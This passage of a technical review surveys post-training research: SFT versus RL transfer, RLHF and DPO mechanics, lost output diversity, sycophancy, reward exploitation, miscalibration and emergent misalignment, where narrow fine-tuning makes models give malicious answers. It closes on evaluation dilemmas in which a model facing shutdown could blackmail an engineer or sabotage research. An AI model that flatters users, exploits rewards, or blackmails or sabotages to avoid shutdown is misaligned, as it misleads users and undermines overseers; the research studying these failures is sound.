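The remedy was to vary the prompts. In each Sokoban example, four random words replaced the commands, and the prompt defined each word. In the card game, the values of the face cards varied. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. "Reasoning" means that the training responses included written-out steps.

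| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces = 10 | Cards, faces = 5 | Cards, faces = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
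| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the failure to follow new instructions, even when the training responses contained only answers. They barely improved performance on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. That rule also requires arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and SFT succeeded at it only when the training responses included written-out reasoning.

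The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same task, so the most successful SFT models learned from an RL model's outputs. The main comparison also leaves out RL with varied prompts, though varying the prompts might have improved RL too. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its average score on the tests in the table and several others, which probably inflates all the results somewhat.

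Adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model worked better than ordinary answer-only SFT but helped less than varied prompts did. Drift from the base model therefore explains only part of the failure to follow new instructions.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that poor transfer may also result from stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, they saw the pattern that Huan and colleagues had reported, with large gains in mathematics but small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight epochs, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above those of the base model.

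The content of the responses mattered too. The table gives scores in percent after eight epochs on about 20,000 examples of each kind.

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
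| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The same loss could therefore raise or lower the programming score by more than 17 points, depending on the training responses. The gains from the arithmetic game suggest that habits such as checking and backtracking can transfer even when the subject matter is narrow. However, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the long mathematics reasoning gained little or got worse on every test. Training on the long reasoning also made the three models tested for safety more likely to answer harmful requests, while training on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect.

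Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, and results on other abilities were mixed. But the SFT model learned from a larger model's reasoning, while the GRPO model learned only from rewards, and the total computation differed. The result therefore shows that SFT can transfer well with a good teacher, but not that the SFT loss is better than GRPO's.

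### Matching the number of responses

RL can still train on far more text than SFT when both use the same problems. GRPO may sample eight responses to each problem, while the SFT dataset often contains one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems, then used either Qwen3-14B or the finished RL model to write responses for SFT.

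In one experiment, the SFT dataset had one correct response for each problem that the model writing the responses could solve. In another, it had the same numbers of correct and wrong responses to each problem as RL had used, for a total of 39,623 correct and 98,641 wrong. The table gives average scores on twelve tests outside mathematics. The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

| Source of the SFT responses | One correct response per problem | About 138,000 responses |
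|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

When SFT used the same number of responses as RL, training on the RL model's outputs matched RL, and training on the mixture scored slightly higher. The 0.6-point lead is weak evidence that SFT can beat RL, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues didn't measure variation between training runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, which scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL, while the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3.

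The number of different responses mattered more than the amount of training. Training for three epochs on only the correct responses took roughly as much computation as one epoch on all 138,000, but the model did worse. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that eight epochs on 2,500 examples worked better than one epoch on 20,000. They trained on long reasoning from a larger model, and such text may take more repetition to learn than responses from a model derived from the student.

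Imitating wrong responses helps, possibly because much of their reasoning is correct. Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade the reasoning in samples of these responses, and it rated 91% as correct or mostly correct before the final answer. Replacing about 10,000 wrong responses with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more responses per problem to the variety of solution methods. Using Qwen3-32B, they identified 138 methods, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle. One response per problem from the RL model covered 101 methods, eight covered 132, and the responses generated during RL covered 137, counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times. Removing rare methods from the SFT data made the trained model use them less on other tests. They also prove, for a one-layer transformer, that SFT can fail on problems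 that need a method rare in its data, while RL learns all the correct methods about equally.

How well RL works also depends on how varied the earlier training data was. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some of the problems are easiest to solve forwards and others backwards. After SFT on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, each model solved about 80% of short problems. RL on longer problems then brought the mixed model to at least 95%, while the forward-only model stalled at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. RL taught the mixed model which method suited each problem, but the researchers saw no new methods emerge.

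RL also changes which problems a model learns from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL prioritizes problems of medium difficulty. GRPO does this automatically because a problem has no effect on training when the sampled responses are all right or all wrong. The paper also reports that the difficulty of SFT data strongly affects transfer in vision-language models. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that SFT transferred better after they removed problems the model had never solved during RL, even though the dataset was smaller.

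The averages in these experiments may partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem 1.1%. Guessing should give about 10%, so this SFT model was probably not giving its answers in the expected form. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ also account for about three quarters of the gap between the RL model and the SFT model trained on one RL-written response per problem. Much of the improvement from training on extra responses may therefore come from stating answers more reliably rather than reasoning better.

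### Whether data from an RL model carry RL's effect

The successful datasets in the experiment with matched responses came mostly from a model that had already finished RL on the same problems, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT can replace RL. SFT on that model's outputs scored 43.7, almost the same as the model's own 43.8. SFT on equally many responses from Qwen3-14B scored 36.7. On Qwen3-8B-Base the gap was smaller, at 42.1 against 39.7. In the toy experiment in RL's Razor and with the reasoning data used by Lin and colleagues, SFT also did well by imitating a model trained with RL.

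RL could be useful here because it selects good methods, or because its responses are close to what the student would write. Hou and colleagues favour the second explanation, but an RL model derived from the student has both advantages. They didn't test an equally large dataset of correct responses from the untrained base model, which would be close to what the student would write but not shaped by RL. The nearest evidence is the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw after SFT on the initial model's own answers. But they didn't match the number of responses to RL, and they measured retention more than transfer.

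The success of 1–0 REINFORCE shows that the loss itself is not what prevents forgetting, because this method applies the SFT loss to correct responses. Unlike in ordinary SFT, the model keeps generating new responses as it learns. If the dataset consists of problems and a way to check answers, this sampling is part of the learning algorithm. If someone saves the responses and trains another model on them, they become training data, and SFT can pass on much of RL's effect.

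## Preference-training algorithms and the failures that follow RLHF

In the experiments on mathematics and card games, a program could reward correct answers, but no program can check whether a reply is helpful or tactful. Developers instead have people or another language model choose between two responses. Preference-training algorithms differ in how they turn these choices into weight updates.

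### From comparisons to weight updates

RLHF first fits a reward model *r* to the comparisons. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> to response *y*<sub>l</sub> depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(*y*<sub>w</sub> preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

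PPO (proximal policy optimization) then samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and changes the weights to increase

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π<sub>θ</sub>‖π<sub>ref</sub>).

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain how it follows from the exact solution of PPO's objective,

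π\*(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*x*). In the Bradley–Terry formula *Z*(*x*) cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two responses:

*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = −E[log σ(β log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)) − β log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)))].

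In theory, PPO and DPO should produce the same policy, but in practice they can produce different ones because comparison data is limited and training is imperfect. PPO keeps generating new responses, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that DPO's pairs must cover the responses any policy might generate, while PPO only needs coverage of those the best policy would generate.

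DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making the preferred response less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Suppose the preferred response starts with probability 0.02 and the rejected one with 0.04. If these fall to 0.01 and 0.005, the gap grows from 0 to log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The preferred response is now half as likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no rater compared.

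*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's update into a part that makes preferred responses more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. Both parts give more weight to pairs the model doesn't yet separate well. The paper finds that the combined updates move steadily towards the final weights, much as they do in supervised training.

Four other methods change parts of this scheme:

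- KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, with a loss that can count bad ones more heavily.
- GRPO works like PPO but scores each response relative to its group, as in the mathematics experiments.
- SimPO resembles DPO but drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with a margin by which the preferred response should win.
- ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage.

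### Six algorithms compared from the inside

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied all six methods to three small models: SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated responses. To measure how clearly each model represents preferences, they computed the difference between its activations for a preferred and a rejected response, then used a linear probe to predict which had been subtracted from which. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer and the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers another language model marks out of ten.

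| Training | SmolLM3, probe | Llama, probe | Qwen3, probe | SmolLM3, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench | Qwen3, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
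| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to decode in all three models. DPO and ORPO made them harder to decode in Llama and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3, and PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. The KTO models scored slightly below the models without preference training on MT-Bench, so easier decoding didn't bring better answers.

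Apart from ORPO, no method moved an MT-Bench score by more than 0.3 points. The models had already learned to follow instructions, so preference training had less left to change. Sinha and colleagues also trained only low-rank updates to the attention weights, with learning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000005, very low for this kind of training. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the models' representations only because they hardly trained the models.

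DPO and SimPO give the cleanest comparison because they used the same data version, learning rate and batch size. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points in two models, and SimPO didn't. GRPO and PPO also shared a data version but used different learning rates. KTO had its own version, and the probe's examples came from the "corresponding" version for each method, so the KTO probe may have had an easier task. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to its heavier penalty for bad responses, but their settings weighted good and bad responses equally.

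The paper reports several random seeds only for its autoencoders' training curves, not for the preference training. Seed variance could therefore explain a four-point drop under DPO, though it is less likely to explain KTO's gains of 8 to 16 points.

ORPO's score on Llama fell from 6.33 to 2.12, with drops in every category of question, which looks like a failed run. ORPO had the highest learning rate of the six, ten times DPO's. Its score also fell on Qwen3, but by less, which suggests that the settings caused the failure rather than one unlucky seed. Either way, the features of a model that can barely answer questions are weak evidence of what ORPO does when it works.

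The feature-level results are less reliable than the probe results. Sinha and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features but track features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132. Either the stated size is wrong or these results come from other autoencoders. They also report that ORPO lowered a feature's median activation by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't go below zero.

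Another problem is that the Llama comparison uses different layers. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 0.0647 at layer 24 of the KTO model and 0.0044 at layer 11 of the model without KTO, so the gap may reflect the choice of layer rather than KTO making the activations harder to describe. On Qwen3, where both autoencoders used layer 24, the errors were 0.529 with KTO and 0.502 without it.

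Sinha and colleagues conclude from crosscoders that DPO rotates shared features and ORPO weakens them. In 17 of their 18 crosscoders, they classed a feature as exclusive to the trained model if its relative norm exceeded 0.5, the value for equal strength in both models. A tiny difference in strength could therefore cause a shared feature to be classed as exclusive. Between 94% and 97% of the features in each crosscoder were never active. The study supports the claim that preference losses can affect decodability differently, but not its account of what each loss does to features.

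### How DPO reduces toxicity

Interventions give a better view of DPO's effects. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO stops GPT-2 medium, a small older model, from writing toxic text. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were most closely aligned with the probe's direction. Several of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

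They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. In every part of the network, the weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic text rather than removing it. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

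Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In models without DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more.

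Many of the neurons that contributed less had vectors that point away from toxicity and had become more active. Setting all the neurons that contributed less to their activity after DPO lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. This can lower toxicity more than DPO does because it leaves out the neurons that work in the opposite direction. An explanation that involves half the neurons is much less specific than one that involves 128.

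The correction doesn't change the finding that the toxic vectors survive and still work. But amplifying seven neurons tenfold might make any model toxic, so the return of toxicity doesn't show that DPO worked by reducing their activity. Neither study compared DPO with SFT or PPO on the same data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out, whereas ordinary fine-tuning might make larger, local ones. Testing this would require training with and without the penalty.

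The toxicity results are consistent with DPO adding roughly the same vector to the activations on every input. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives this effect for a single choice between two next tokens, but notes that no common direction follows when the tokens differ from example to example. Toxic and ordinary continuations always differ in the same respect, whereas general preference data mix accuracy, tone, length and much else, so one vector is less likely to be enough for them.

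### Lost diversity

After RLHF, a model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but produced less diverse outputs.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how optimization can reduce the diversity of a model's answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B*, and the reference model gives both equally often. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The trained model's odds of *A* against *B* are exp(0.405/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, the model gives *A* 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 it gives *A* 98% of the time, and with no penalty it always does. Weakening the penalty therefore exaggerates the preference in the data.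 DPO has the same solution, so it doesn't avoid the problem. SFT on responses that are 60% *A* would ideally give *A* 60% of the time, so any loss of diversity under SFT comes mainly from its training data.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models with checkpoints published after every stage of training. The Think models learned from reasoning written out by two teacher models, and the Instruct models from a broader set of sources. Both went through SFT, DPO and then RL with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's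 diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full recipes, SFT caused the largest drop, so preference training isn't the only cause of uniform answers. The training data also mattered. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the more varied examples in Instruct's data restored some of that diversity. DPO removed much more from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. The comparison doesn't isolate DPO's effect, because the two models started DPO with different amounts of diversity and trained on different preference pairs.

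Part of RL-Zero's advantage in diversity comes from its varied wrong answers. RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, most of the diversity loss remained on mathematics and instruction following, but less than a tenth remained on one programming test.

A math-trained RL-Zero model and a Think model that had to answer without reasoning both solved about 49% of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Forcing the Think model to skip its reasoning is unusual, but the comparison shows that a loss of diversity can matter even when accuracy is the same.

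Which responses developers sample for comparison also affects diversity. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze IPO, a relative of DPO whose solution depends on how often each response wins against the others sampled. Suppose *A* beats *B* 70% of the time and both beat a poor response *C* 95% of the time. If raters see all three equally often, *A*'s average win rate is 0.133 higher than *B*'s. If 60% of the sampled responses are *A*, 35% *B* and 5% *C*, as they might be when a good model writes them, the difference rises to 0.19. With a KL penalty of 0.05 and a reference model that gives *A* and *B* equal probability, this change in sampling alone raises the odds that the trained model produces *A* rather than *B* from about 14 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

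Sampling from the current model limits forgetting, but it can also make training unstable. Chen and colleagues prove that when each round's model supplies the responses for the next round, repeated training can collapse onto a few responses, or oscillate if the preferences form a cycle. They also find settings that guarantee stability, such as less aggressive updates.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. Its main source seems to be the preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work that found raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

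Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the problem worse. For a prompt that contains a false claim, let *p* be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing responses and *m*<sub>0</sub> its average over the others. With the exact solution above, the probability of agreeing changes by

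*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *Z*.

If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and agreement earns 0.2 more reward, then with β = 0.1 the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward raises this to 7%. A model that already assigns high probability to the correct answer is therefore less affected. Stronger optimization (a smaller β) increases the effect of a small bias in the reward.

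Training can also make a type of response more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while agreeing responses get 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.3. Training with β = 2 makes agreement rarer, but training with β = 1 makes it more common, because the few agreeing responses with a reward of 3 gain more probability than the others lose.

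Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy can rise even though the model's weights do not change, so replacing PPO with another way of maximizing the same reward is unlikely to solve the problem. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

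One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. Of all the policies that meet this limit, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty prevents RLHF from amplifying sycophancy but does not address the cause, as better raters would.

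### Errors in the reward model

Even with unbiased raters, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to score responses unlike any of them. It will score some of these responses too high, and an optimizer that searches for high rewards will find them. Raheja and Pochhi describe a typical pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the model being trained moves further from the reference model, while the true quality of the responses rises at first and then falls. A familiar example is a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores, which leads to padded answers.

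More and better-chosen comparisons should reduce reward-model errors, but they would not fix sycophancy, because the reward model would only learn raters' preference for sycophantic answers more accurately. The two problems therefore need different remedies, although stronger optimization makes both worse.

DPO is also vulnerable to reward exploitation, even without a separate reward model, because its log-ratio acts as an implicit reward that is unreliable for responses the reference model rarely writes. PPO enforces its KL constraint during training, whereas DPO enforces it only at the ideal solution, so DPO can overfit the preference pairs more easily. SFT has no reward to exploit, but it can learn a bias towards long answers from its examples.

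### Miscalibration and confident guessing

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated but may lose this calibration after RLHF. The review doesn't separate the effect of the preference data from that of the optimization.

Optimizing for reward could by itself make a model overconfident. Suppose a model correctly assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. Next-token prediction favors keeping those probabilities because they minimize the expected loss. But if a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the first answer. It then assigns nearly 100% to an answer that is right 60% of the time, even though the reward contains no errors. A strong KL penalty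 would limit this shift. Raters who prefer confident answers would increase it, and that part would come from the data.

Uniform answers make overconfidence harder to detect. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate than a single attempt. The models often repeated the same misconception, so agreement among their answers did not show that the answers were true.

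SFT can also teach a model to guess through example responses that contain facts the model hasn't learned. The loss raises the probability of these responses anyway. The model may memorize the facts, but it may also learn to answer similar questions confidently whether or not it knows the answer. This risk depends on what the model already knows, so the same dataset could be harmless for one model and encourage another to invent facts.

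RL can discourage guessing if the reward distinguishes a wrong answer from "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −*c* and declining earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With *c* = 0, as in the usual reward for correct answers, even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than declining.

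## Predicting how alignment training generalizes

Developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet, so they would like to predict its behaviour in the rest from the training method and the internal changes it caused. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence from the base model predicted how much earlier ability a model lost. However, KL divergence measures only how much a model's outputs have changed, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do instead.

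### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows how hard such predictions can be. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and expressed a willingness to harm people. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from that work. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational had this effect. The second control suggests that the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

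The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the finding to other data and to RL. For SFT, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one subject at a time. Every subject produced broad misalignment, which they defined as intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

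They also used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and this too caused broad misalignment. A model prompted to be wrong had written the SFT responses, and it might have passed on traits that a reader wouldn't notice. The RL result makes this explanation of the SFT findings less likely, because o3-mini wrote its own responses and received only a score for each.

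Whether the starting model had safety training mattered more under RL than under SFT. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned under SFT as the ordinary version did, but o3-mini became substantially more misaligned under RL if it had no safety training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when training uses the model's own responses, which makes sense because RL can reward harmful advice only if the model sometimes gives it. Because the experiment used a different model for each method, it shows that both can cause emergent misalignment but doesn't show which causes more.

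### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was trained on the model's activations on pretraining text. They ran the models on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

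The strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire.

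Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars makes a malicious character more active because such a character would give that advice. The character also has views on many other subjects, so the misbehaviour spreads to those subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites related work by Soligo and others, who found that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject. If so, emergent misalignment resembles the earlier experiments in which networks preferred a feature that was easy to learn.

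*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. However, they conclude that related subject matter isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of a language model also matters. A filter for villainous content alone could therefore miss some of the risk.

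Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training and exposes the pretrained model underneath. Some evidence supports this, as Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60). But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in models that had never had safety training.

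The features also gave some information about how the models misbehaved. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. That comparison used one seed per dataset.

### How much training it takes

To test how general the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared their completions of 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They subtracted the secure-code model's result to control for damage that any fine-tuning might do. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one, so testing a single seed could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about them.

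Larger models were more susceptible, and the two that consistently became misaligned both had more than 200 billion parameters. But this size is not a general threshold, because training on reckless medical advice instead of code made all 12 models misaligned, including the small ones.

They also saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. The table covers every training run on code in which the model ended up misaligned. Training lasted about 40 steps, and "task learned" is how much of the model's final skill at writing insecure code that version already had.

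| Model | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

Stopping training at the last safe step kept, on average, 93% of the task performance. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions weren't available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

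Early stopping helps, but it doesn't make the effect predictable. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 and differed by a factor of two between seeds of Qwen3-235B, so a developer has to test for misalignment during training to find it. A version that passes may still be unsafe. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. With medical data, misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the task progress on average, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned.

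Zhang and colleagues found a closer link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. In most cases, the lower the loss on the training data, the more misaligned the model became.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, to see whether any schedule could reach an equally low loss with less misalignment. None did so by a meaningful margin. On 24 questions about harmful behaviour, one run scored 14.4 points out of 100 better than another despite having a lower loss. With all 320 questions, the largest such advantage was 1.5 points, so the apparent exception was mostly noise.

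The two studies may not conflict. Financial advice is closer to medical advice than to code, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came early with medical advice. A model's score on a task can also level off while its training loss keeps falling. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the loss, a lower learning rate may have helped GPT-4o mainly because the model fitted the data less closely.

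Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even without harmful training data. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. This is a good reason to compare every result with that of a model fine-tuned on harmless data, as Schreiber and Goldstein did.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

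Training can make a model misbehave far outside the situations it was trained on, but good behaviour often doesn't generalize that far. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In one, a model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

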